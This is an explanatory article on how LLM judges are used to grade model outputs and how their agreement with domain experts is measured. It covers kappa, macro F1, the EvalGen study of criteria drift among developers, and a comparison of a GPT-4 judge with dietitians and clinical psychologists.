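# LLM judges and expert judgement: do automated evaluation criteria diverge from human preferences in specialised fields?

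## How an LLM judge works and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare pieces of text, usually the answers of other language models. Some writers call it a model grader. Researchers use judges to score benchmarks, and developers use them to decide whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one. The standards a judge applies may come from doctors or lawyers, from the developers, or from another language model. In a specialised field, it is an open question whether the judge's verdicts match those of a domain expert, meaning a person trained and working in that field, such as a dietitian or a lawyer.

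LLM judging spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with 58 human graders on 80 general questions, from travel writing to algebra. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of comparisons, while the humans agreed with each other in 81%. Zheng and colleagues counted their graders as experts, but most were graduate students, so the result is weak evidence that a judge would match a physician on a question about drug doses.

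LLM judges are attractive mainly because human grading is slow and expensive, especially when experts do it. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer, but not a care plan or a legal memo, which can be written well in many different ways. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly for the same reason. An LLM judge can read the answer itself and explain its verdict, and it can grade more answers than any panel of experts could. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in five weeks for *Reliability without Validity*.

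Judges' verdicts also serve as rewards in training. A model produces answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how this extends reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can verify the result. A flawed standard does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because it influences how the next model behaves instead of only misinforming readers.

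### Three judging formats

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and returns the better one, or a tie. The instructions can be very short, like the sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes the model as an expert evaluator and lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation as things to consider. Some judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. This bias has nearly vanished in some newer models but not in all. Norman and colleagues found almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in the small model Qwen 3 8B it was equivalent to one position winning about 69% of the time. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since ten chatbots make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

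Scoring answers individually costs less than comparing them in pairs. The judge receives one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10, sometimes with a separate number for each quality, such as accuracy or clarity. Developers may add a reference answer for the judge to compare against. But a 7 has no fixed meaning, and scores tend to vary more than pairwise results from one judge to another. The same judge can also contradict its own scores when it compares answers in pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which a judge scored each answer twice, then compared the same answers directly, and often preferred the one with the lower average score.

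With a checklist, the judge receives an answer and a list of criteria, and marks each criterion "met" or "not met". The list is called a rubric, though many people also use that word for a set of scored qualities. The criteria often carry different weights, and a program adds up the points. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, built a large medical example, with 6,411 physician-written criteria for 1,536 questions. An answer's score in this benchmark is the share of available points it earns, but an answer containing any of the listed safety-critical errors scores zero.

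Checklists make it easy to see where an answer lost points, but they are biased towards longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. When Zhao and colleagues told two models to write at different lengths, scores rose by about 0.058, out of a maximum of 1, for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of that gain may come from useful content, since a model told to be detailed also includes more facts.

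### Criteria mismatch and application error

When a judge and the experts disagree, the fault may lie in the rubric or in the judge. An invented example shows the difference.

Suppose a clinic tests a chatbot that suggests meals to people with advanced kidney disease, whose dietitians have told them to limit potassium. Some of the chatbot's answers recommend a salt substitute made from potassium chloride. The dietitians reject those answers.

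If the rubric has criteria for low sodium, clear wording and practical recipes but none for potassium, the judge can apply every criterion correctly and still pass the dangerous answers. This is a criteria mismatch, in which the rubric rewards something other than what the experts care about or omits something they do care about. It would be an application error if the rubric included the criterion "avoids ingredients high in potassium", which the dietitians fully accept, but the judge marked it as met because it failed to connect the salt substitute with potassium.

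An overall agreement figure does not show which of these faults a judge has. Suppose the dietitians approve 60 of the chatbot's 100 answers and reject 40, 20 of them only because of the salt substitute. A judge with either fault passes those 20 along with the 60 good answers and rejects the other 20. It agrees with the dietitians on 80 of the 100 answers in both cases, and every other statistic calculated from those verdicts is also identical. The faults need different repairs, because adding a potassium criterion fixes the mismatch but does not help if the judge would misapply that criterion.

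To find the fault, the clinic has to ask the dietitians to mark the answers against each criterion in the rubric, as well as judge them overall. Any difference between their marks and the judge's comes from an error in applying the rubric or from an ambiguous criterion. If the marks match but the total score still differs from the dietitians' own view of which answers are good, the rubric is wrong. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey between how well people build rubrics and how faithfully judges apply them.

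Real rubrics can require things the prompt doesn't ask for. In the benchmark from Zhao and colleagues, the prompts ask only for an interpretation of the case, but some criteria require the answer to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, so a model can reach the right conclusion and still lose points. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that a named source lets a clinician check the advice. A physician who wanted only the right conclusion would say the requirement doesn't match what they wanted. The experts' standards may also change, since people revise their criteria as they grade, which researchers call criteria drift.

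### Agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. Excluding ties raises it. The 85% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 falls to 66% when ties are included. Lopsided data inflate it even more. If experts pass 90 of 100 answers and a judge passes all 100, raw agreement is 90%, even though the judge missed all 10 bad answers.

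Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. In the example, the experts pass 90% and the judge 100%, so both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means the raters agree less than chance would predict.

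Macro F1 addresses the same problem by giving "met" and "not met" equal weight, however rare either is. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses that the experts confirm, and recall is the share of the experts' uses that the judge finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores. The judge that marks everything "met" gets an F1 of 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.47.

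Three invented judges, each with 90% raw agreement on 100 answers, show how far the figures can diverge:

| Judge | Experts pass | Judge passes | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Finds 5 of 10 bad answers, wrongly fails 5 good ones | 90 | 90 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Finds 45 of 50 bad answers, wrongly fails 5 good ones | 50 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The last two rows also show a weakness of kappa. Both judges make ten mistakes, five in each direction, but kappa is much lower where bad answers are rare. Safety data often consist almost entirely of one label, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected statistics. Common descriptions of kappa values, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, are arbitrary and do not account for how rare a label is.

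A gap between raw agreement and kappa can reflect how ties are counted as well as chance agreement. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, their best judge by kappa on the questions from Zheng's study, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one third, but that estimate would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which they exclude from raw agreement and appear to include in kappa.

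An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges checked chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis against seven criteria. Their overall kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

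For graded scores, plain kappa is too harsh, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as badly as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so that the near miss costs 1 and the distant one 16:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

Some researchers use the distance itself instead of its square. Squaring tends to give higher values, as *Automatic evaluation of degree of cleanliness in capsule endoscopy* points out, so readers need to know which version a study used.

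Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat scores as ordered or unordered. Agreement can look stronger or weaker depending on the statistic. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), which tested older models, reports raw agreement with humans of up to 79%, kappas of 0.34 to 0.44, and alphas of 0.49 to 0.60 when it treats the ratings as ordered.

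Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If experts rank four chatbots A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, B, D, C, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

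A good ranking may be all a developer needs to choose between chatbots, but it is not enough for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to send, because a judge that gives every answer two points too many still ranks them perfectly. Correlation coefficients do not detect this kind of error either. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa.

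### Inter-expert agreement as the yardstick

Experts disagree with each other too, so a kappa is not good or bad in itself. Researchers therefore usually compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. If two physicians agree on three quarters of criteria, it makes little sense to demand that a judge agree with each of them on 95%.

Agreement among experts varies a lot, even within medicine. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, two physicians who marked the same 911 items agreed on 75.6% of them, for a kappa of 0.51. The Chinese physicians in the study by Zhao and colleagues had a mean kappa of 0.81 against a reference built from their colleagues' marks. A judge with a kappa of 0.7 would be well above the first figure but below the second. The judge that Zhao and colleagues tested exceeded both, with a kappa of 0.86 against the physicians'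 majority vote. Its macro F1 was 0.93, compared with a mean of 0.90 for the physicians themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median judge-expert kappa of 0.78 across ten studies, which sounds good but is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts in each study agreed with each other.

Human graders can disagree widely in law. For *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, three reviewers graded each of 45 exam solutions out of 100 without seeing each other's marks. Their highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The judge's score was typically 10.8 points from the reviewers' mean. These figures measure different things, and an average is easier to match than any single reviewer's mark. They therefore do not show that the judge could replace a reviewer, for which researchers have stricter statistical tests.

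Agreement with human ratings stops being a useful measure of an LLM judge when the human raters barely agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated how comprehensively models analysed human rights cases, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.09, close to chance. Three LLM judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.41, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.16 to 0.33. The judges clearly shared some standard that the humans did not. But the average score of three people who hardly agree is mostly noise, so even an ideal judge would have struggled to predict it.

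### Matching verdicts for different reasons

A judge can agree with the experts as often as they agree with each other, but for different reasons. In the kidney clinic, a judge might reject the salt-substitute answers because they happen to be short. Its verdicts would match the dietitians' until the chatbot started writing longer answers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often models give the same reasons as people for preferring an answer. They took comparisons that human annotators had already explained, split each explanation into separate reasons, and counted how many of those reasons a model also gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the humans' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's match with the human reasons was almost 50% lower than o3's. One task asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called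 Tips. The humans preferred the answer that named the product and kept to the limit. o3-mini chose the same answer, but it cited the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

Even the best models gave only about 40% of the reasons that the human annotators wrote down. That figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, since a judge may have a good reason that the annotators did not write down. But o3-mini did fail to check the limit, and a reader who saw only its verdict would not have known.

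An LLM judge can defend a wrong verdict coherently, so a convincing explanation does not show that the verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, people read explanations that judges had written for wrong verdicts and tried to infer each verdict. They inferred the judge's wrong verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time.

### Expert preference, lay preference and correctness

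"Agreement with humans" can mean agreement with lay users or with experts. A lay user, who would use the service but has no training in the field, may like a detailed and reassuring meal plan, while a dietitian may prefer a shorter one because a worried patient will actually follow it. Neither preference settles the factual question of whether the plan gets the potassium content of a banana right. A judge can also agree with one group much more often than with the other. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) found that a GPT-4 judge agreed with lay users in 80% of comparisons about diet but with dietitians in only 64%.

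Predicting preferences is also a different skill from spotting errors. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong measure when the true answer is known, because it treats the reference as one more fallible rater. Norman and colleagues tested the same 21 judges on human preferences and on a benchmark of objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on preferences, with a kappa of 0.47, but second to last on correctness, with 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar kappa on preferences, 0.49, but scored 0.88 on correctness.

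## EvalGen: developers who changed their criteria while grading

Agreement statistics mean little if the human graders change their minds about what counts as a good answer. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched software developers do this. The developers needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they discovered some of their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

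They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool for building validators, which check outputs automatically using either code or an LLM judge. Code can count words or look for a forbidden phrase, while a vaguer quality such as friendliness usually requires an LLM judge. Small changes in the wording of a judge's prompt can change its verdicts, so somebody has to check the validators too.

### How EvalGen builds validators

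EvalGen runs inside ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. The developer starts with a prompt and a batch of model outputs for it. GPT-4 suggests pass-or-fail criteria based on the prompt. The developer can reword, delete or add criteria, and choose whether code or an LLM judge checks each one. The developer can instead write the criteria from scratch, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.

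GPT-4 then writes several candidate validators for each criterion, because one criterion can be checked in quite different ways. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier tool, gives the example of conciseness. A validator could limit the response to three sentences, limit it to 25 words, or ask a language model whether it is concise.

While the candidates run, the developer grades outputs as good or bad, and can type a reason for a bad grade. EvalGen alternates between showing outputs that look bad and outputs that look good. An output looks bad if it fails validators that most outputs pass. When the developer stops grading, EvalGen displays a report card and, for each criterion, keeps the candidate that best fits the grades. The developer may have graded only ten or twenty outputs by then. Grading all of them would give a more reliable result but make the validators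 unnecessary.

The main weakness of this design is that each grade covers a whole output. EvalGen reasonably assumes that a good output meets every criterion, but a bad grade doesn't show which criterion the output failed. As in the kidney clinic, only separate grades for each criterion would show that. Shankar and colleagues chose whole-output grades to save time. Four of the nine developers who tried EvalGen asked to grade by criterion.

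### Coverage, false failure rate and alignment

EvalGen measures how well validators fit the grades with two numbers. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the validators catch, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject:

coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one validator / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail at least one validator / all good outputs

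An output fails overall if it fails any one validator, so adding a validator can never reduce the number of bad outputs caught or good outputs rejected. A long list may catch more bad outputs, but it also tends to reject more good ones.

Alignment combines the two. It is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + (1 − false failure rate))

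A harmonic mean is low if either of its parts is low. Validators that reject everything have a coverage of 1 but also a false failure rate of 1, so their alignment is 0. Validators that pass everything also get 0, because their coverage is 0.

The published paper calls alignment "the F1 score", which isn't quite right. F1 includes precision, which depends on how common bad outputs are. Alignment combines the share of bad outputs caught with the share of good outputs passed, neither of which changes merely because the batch contains more bad outputs.

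### EvalGen against SPADE

Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, which is fully automatic. SPADE infers what a developer cares about from the history of edits to a prompt. For example, a developer who tells a film recommendation prompt not to mention the user's race has probably seen an output that did so, or worries about getting one. GPT-4 turns each edit into candidate validators, often producing more than 50 after a handful of edits. SPADE then uses a small set of graded outputs to find the fewest validators that reach a required coverage without exceeding a limit on false failures.

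The comparison used two prompts, both run on GPT-3.5 Turbo. One asked for descriptions of 100 Amazon products that were based on product details and customer reviews but mentioned no weaknesses. The other asked for symptoms, medications and other facts from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, leaving out anything that could identify the patient. Two of the researchers graded every output, and judged 49 of the product descriptions and 27 of the medical summaries to be bad. SPADE used all of these grades, but EvalGen used only 16 for each prompt. The researchers also chose EvalGen's criteria, as a user would.

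| | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| False failure rate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alignment | 66.46% | 54.35% | 48.29% | 48.29% |

For the product descriptions, one minus EvalGen's false failure rate is 0.61, so its alignment is 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.6646. For SPADE, the same calculation gives 2 × 0.49 × 0.61 / (0.49 + 0.61) = 0.5435. EvalGen's four validators caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions, and SPADE's nine caught about 24.

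EvalGen did clearly better than SPADE here, but it still didn't do well. Both tools rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. The researchers had wanted a false failure rate of at most 10%, but SPADE could not find a workable set of validators until they raised the limit to 40%. They then used the same limit for EvalGen. Based on the counts, the kappa between the validators and the human grades is about 0.34 for EvalGen and about 0.10 for SPADE.

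The two tools performed equally on the medical summaries, each missing 18 of the 27 bad ones. Choosing the criteria by hand required two fewer validators but did not catch any more bad summaries.

SPADE's validators had both faults that can make a judge disagree with experts. For the medical summaries, SPADE added a check for neutral tone that the researchers considered unnecessary, which is a criteria mismatch. For the product descriptions, it used code to detect negative comments by searching for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". The criterion was fine, but a description can criticise a product in many other words, so the code was bound to make application errors. EvalGen used an LLM judge for that criterion instead.

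The comparison is modest evidence that people should choose the criteria. It covers only two prompts, and the same research team chose EvalGen's criteria and supplied the grades it had to match. Shankar and colleagues describe the comparison as a sanity check on the software before the user study.

### Nine developers and 100 tweets

The EvalGen researchers recruited participants for their user study through a Twitter post seeking people interested in who validates the validators. They took the first nine who had built systems with language models for a company or product, including software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. The researchers asked them to build validators for a prompt that told GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and write a sentence about each, without extracting hashtags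 as entities. Participants had 100 tweets and up to 40 minutes, and they thought aloud as they worked. They could change the task, and one switched to classifying the tweets by sentiment.

Seven of the nine participants got suggested criteria from GPT-4 before grading anything, though one of them wrote a criterion first. The other two began by grading five to ten outputs. Eight participants were pleasantly surprised by the suggestions, and one said they cured writer's block. Participants typically deleted some of the suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own.

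According to an earlier version of the paper, one of the two participants who graded first said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant, who had started with the suggestions, regretted it and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

### Two kinds of drift

The first kind of drift was adding criteria. Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they came across a type of bad output they hadn't seen before. This was awkward in EvalGen because they had to wait for the validators to finish running, go past the report card and start the process again.

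The second kind was reinterpreting an existing criterion, which the same five participants also did. Two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with even one entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Hashtags caused more confusion. Some outputs repeated a hashtag such as #justdoit, while others gave only the entity's name, such as "Nike" for #Nike. One participant noticed the inconsistency and began to wonder whether the plain name was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

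Two other participants eventually disagreed about this. One didn't want Nike extracted if the tweet mentioned it only as #Nike. The other wanted it extracted without the #. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked only for the # character, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. More grading would not have helped the first participant, because all the candidate validators interpreted the rule the same way. It is hard to call this an application error, because the code correctly applied one reading of an ambiguous rule. The first participant worked out which reading they wanted only after grading several outputs.

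Drift also distorted the grades. One participant twice rejected outputs they thought were acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. EvalGen then chose validators to fit those grades, so a high alignment score in such a case partly measures agreement with a standard the person has already given up.

At the end, participants rated their agreement that the validators aligned with their grades, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). The ratings ran from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. The ratings give little support to that explanation, since the five participants who showed both kinds of drift gave an average of 4.0 and the other four gave 3.5. But the lowest rating came from one of those four, the participant who had begun to wonder about hashtags. Moving that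 person into the drift group would reverse the comparison, so nine ratings are too few to test the explanation.

Five participants also doubted their own grades on some criteria, such as word limits, which code can check more reliably than a person. Agreement with human grades is the wrong target for these. Another participant objected to having a single limit on false failures, because some criteria "must absolutely pass" while others matter less. That objection would be stronger in medicine, where one missed drug interaction can matter more than several clumsy sentences.

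### Could the developers have fixed their criteria in advance?

At least five of the nine people in the study changed their criteria, but this doesn't show that they had to. The study therefore can't establish Shankar and colleagues' conclusion that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before people have judged some outputs. One of the two people who graded first was among the five and the other wasn't, which is weak evidence that grading first doesn't reliably prevent drift.

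The participants were also developers working on a general task that someone else had chosen. They had little reason to hold settled views about hashtags, and some of the apparent drift may just be people working out what the task was. Dietitians and teachers, whose criteria other researchers have studied, might start with firmer standards, since a dietitian, for example, has spent years thinking about potassium.

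But experts can't know from their professional training which mistakes a particular chatbot will make. A dietitian could write a careful rubric for kidney patients and still not think of salt substitutes until the chatbot recommended one. So the weaker claim, that people write better criteria once they have seen some outputs, is plausible for experts too.

Other research supports this weaker claim. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight data scientists and engineers who had used an LLM judge to compare how well models wrote news headlines. Participants said they needed several rounds to refine their criteria, and one struggled because they had to enter criteria before seeing any outputs. These participants were also technical staff working on a general task, so the study has much the same limits.

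The problem is also older than LLM judges. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) used the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category, such as spam, which can make their labels inconsistent.

However, people can grade the same work differently even when their criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate ideas for research projects in two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher saw one idea twice without being told. Their two overall ratings of that idea were only moderately consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would mean perfect repeatability). But Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to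 originality, clarity and six other qualities.

Researchers who look only at grades, without asking for reasons, can therefore easily mistake noise for drift. But noise doesn't account for the drift among EvalGen's users, who were thinking aloud and could say what they were changing. The Duke survey also couldn't have detected the first kind of drift, because it fixed the eight qualities in advance and nobody could add another.

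### Learning or lowering the bar

Even when criteria really change, the new ones may not be better. The two participants who relaxed the proper noun rule may have learned that a list with one odd entry is still useful and that their first rule was too strict. Or they may have got used to a mediocre model and stopped expecting it to follow instructions. Shankar and colleagues say that participants reinterpreted criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior", which is compatible with both explanations.

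Adding a criterion is easier to defend than relaxing one. The kidney clinic's dietitians might see a salt substitute in a recipe and add a rule against it, having noticed an existing danger. They might also start by requiring every recipe to be safe, then require only most to be safe after seeing fifty bad answers, which makes patients no safer. Either change could bring the dietitians' grades closer to the judge's, and an agreement statistic would not distinguish between them.

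The study had no independent measure of whether an output was good, so it can't separate the two explanations. A possible test would be to show the original and relaxed versions of a criterion to people who need the entities and haven't seen the model's outputs. If they also preferred the relaxed version, that would suggest the developers had learned something by grading.

### Whether criteria ever settle

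Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if participants had been given another hour or two beyond the study's 40 minutes. Participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, so the researchers expect new outputs to bring further changes. They compare this to the law, where new cases keep arriving and standards are never fully settled, and mention the US Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1964 that he knew obscenity when he saw it. Following the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, they argue that such judgments can be subjective without being irrational. They also ask whether there is any "ground truth" set of labels for a tool to collect.

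If the model and the prompt stay the same, a developer who keeps reading outputs will presumably stop finding new kinds of mistake at some point. Practical advice for developers assumes this. *Q: How many examples do I need for an eval?*, a guide on hamel.dev, a website about evaluating AI systems, recommends reviewing at least 100 records of a system's behaviour and continuing until new ones no longer reveal or alter any type of failure. Some of EvalGen's users stopped after 10 grades, far short of that minimum. A new model or an edited prompt can also produce new failures, and the developer then has to start reading again.

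Criteria may also settle faster when people start with a better list. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, built a tool called Attune that compares records, such as essays or patient notes, and derives criteria from their differences. Before building it, they watched 12 practitioners use an ordinary chat interface and discover their criteria bit by bit, much like EvalGen's users. They later gave Attune to eight people with expertise in healthcare, law, education or AI evaluation. All eight changed the list of criteria, adding one or two or deleting up to three, but they rarely went back to it afterwards.

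This is some evidence that drift partly comes from seeing too little of the data at the start. It is weaker than it looks, because the participants had only 35 to 40 minutes and may have trusted a plausible list too much. They also often wanted to rewrite a criterion's definition, but Attune only let them add or delete whole criteria, so the second kind of drift had little chance to appear. Participants kept adjusting how the criteria combined into a score. For instance, an emergency surgeon wanted altered consciousness to count for more in an alcohol overdose than in an injury, which a plain list of criteria would not capture.

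If criteria keep changing, a judge fitted to one batch of grades can go out of date. Zhang and colleagues tested this by tuning an LLM judge to the first survey's ratings and using it to pick ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but an idea repeated unchanged from the first survey rose by 0.44 points, so the higher scores alone don't show that the tuning worked. After each researcher's change on the repeated idea was subtracted, the difference was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The interval includes positive values, so the tuning may still have helped.

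Shankar and colleagues draw their remedy from teaching. Teachers often revise a rubric when they notice a common error halfway through a pile of scripts, then regrade the ones they have already marked. EvalGen's users could also revisit earlier grades, and several did, but they had no easy way to add a criterion while grading. The comparison is limited because a teacher has a fixed number of scripts to grade, while a chatbot keeps producing answers. One participant asked whether they would have to repeat the entire process to keep their validators up to date. Shankar and colleagues say that developers may need to regrade, or rethink their criteria, whenever the outputs change.

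## Dietitians and psychologists compared with a model judge

EvalGen's users were developers, and the study didn't test whether specialists would have accepted their criteria. Szymanski and colleagues recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, and compared their preferences between chatbot answers with an LLM judge's. The judge agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other, and the written reasons suggest that the judge and the experts favoured different qualities in an answer.

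GPT-4 judged answers from GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo. All three models have long been superseded, and newer judges have matched physicians in some medical tests. The scores are therefore out of date, but the reasons for the disagreement may stay relevant for longer.

### 25 prompts per field

Each field had 25 prompts, and each of the two models answered every prompt. The experts and the judge picked the answer they preferred overall and gave reasons. They also answered questions about particular aspects, such as which answer was clearer. The judge did all this once with a general instruction and once with an instruction to act as an expert in the field. In a follow-up, lay users compared the answers about diet.

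The table shows how often each pair of raters chose the same answer overall, with an approximate kappa in brackets.

| | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% (0.50) | 72% (0.44) |
| Judge with experts | 64% (0.28) | 60% (0.20) |
| Judge acting as an expert, with experts | 68% (0.36) | 64% (0.28) |
| Judge with lay users | 80% (0.60) | |
| Judge acting as an expert, with lay users | 76% (0.52) | |

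The kappas are calculated with chance agreement set at 50%, which assumes that each of the two answers is equally likely to be picked. The judge and the dietitians agreed 64% of the time, so their kappa is (0.64 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.28. The real values may be lower, because GPT-4o was the stronger model and its answers may have been preferred in most comparisons. If the judge and the dietitians had each picked GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 58% and their kappa would be 0.14.

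The paper's abstract gives only the 68% and 64% that the judge reached when acting as an expert, which makes the judge look slightly better than it did with a general instruction. *Evaluation Workflows for Large Language Models (LLMs) that Integrate Domain Expertise* (Szymanski, 2025), a summary of doctoral research, repeats both figures but attaches them to the wrong fields.

### How firm is the gap?

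The judge agreed with the dietitians on 64% of prompts, 11 points below the dietitians' agreement with each other. For the psychologists, the gap was 12 points. The 64% figure is imprecise because it represents 16 of only 25 prompts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 80%, which includes both the 50% expected by chance and the dietitians' own 75%.

The comparison with the experts may also favour the judge. Every figure for the judge is a multiple of 4%, or one prompt in 25, so Szymanski and colleagues presumably reduced the experts' votes to one verdict per prompt, though they don't say how. If they took the majority, the judge's 64% should be compared with how often individual experts agree with that majority, which is typically 75% to 85% of the time for experts who agree with each other 75% of the time.

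So the true gap could be larger than 11 points or close to zero. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but 25 verdicts could not produce one that small at these rates of agreement. The calculation may have treated several experts' votes on the same prompt as independent evidence. The gap was about the same size in both fields, which is slight evidence that it is real, but both results came from the same judge and the same pair of answering models.

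### What "clear" meant

The written reasons are more informative than the percentages. When explaining why one answer was clearer, the judge tended to cite detail, while the experts tended to want something short that a client could follow safely. In the kidney clinic, a judge like this might prefer a page on the potassium content of forty foods to three sentences that include a warning about salt substitutes. A dietitian could well choose the three sentences, and both could give clarity as their reason.

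This disagreement is hard to classify as either a criteria mismatch or an application error. Everyone accepted "clear" as a criterion, but the word had two possible readings. The hashtag rule in the EvalGen study was ambiguous in the same way. A more specific question, such as which answer a worried client could act on without further help, might have removed some of the disagreement without changing the judge.

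The experts also noticed harmful advice that the judge missed. This is more serious than the finding about overly long answers, because harmful advice can injure a client. It is unclear whether the judge failed to recognise the harm, since it was prompted to choose the "human-preferred" answer, not the safest one. It could have detected a risky suggestion and still predicted that most people would like the answer.

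The judge's reasons are also weaker evidence than the experts'. The prompt had the judge give its reasons only after the verdict, so they may be plausible justifications for a choice made on other grounds. If the judge favoured longer answers, for example, it would probably give reasons such as "more detailed".

The study is too small to show which aspects of an answer a judge assesses well. Each field had about 50 answers to aspect questions, spread over five categories, which leaves around ten per category. The most striking result was for clarity in psychology, where the judge agreed with the psychologists 70% of the time under the general instruction but only 40% when told to act as an expert. That is a fall from about seven answers to four. Even if the judge changed its verdict on only those three answers, a standard test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.25, so chance could explain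 the fall. Another possible explanation is that a model imitating a psychologist might favour technical language, which real psychologists avoid with clients.

### Did the judge inherit lay preferences?

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the judge's preferences came from its training. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and those people are often not experts in the subject. A model trained this way might favour the same kinds of answers when it judges, including long and thorough ones.

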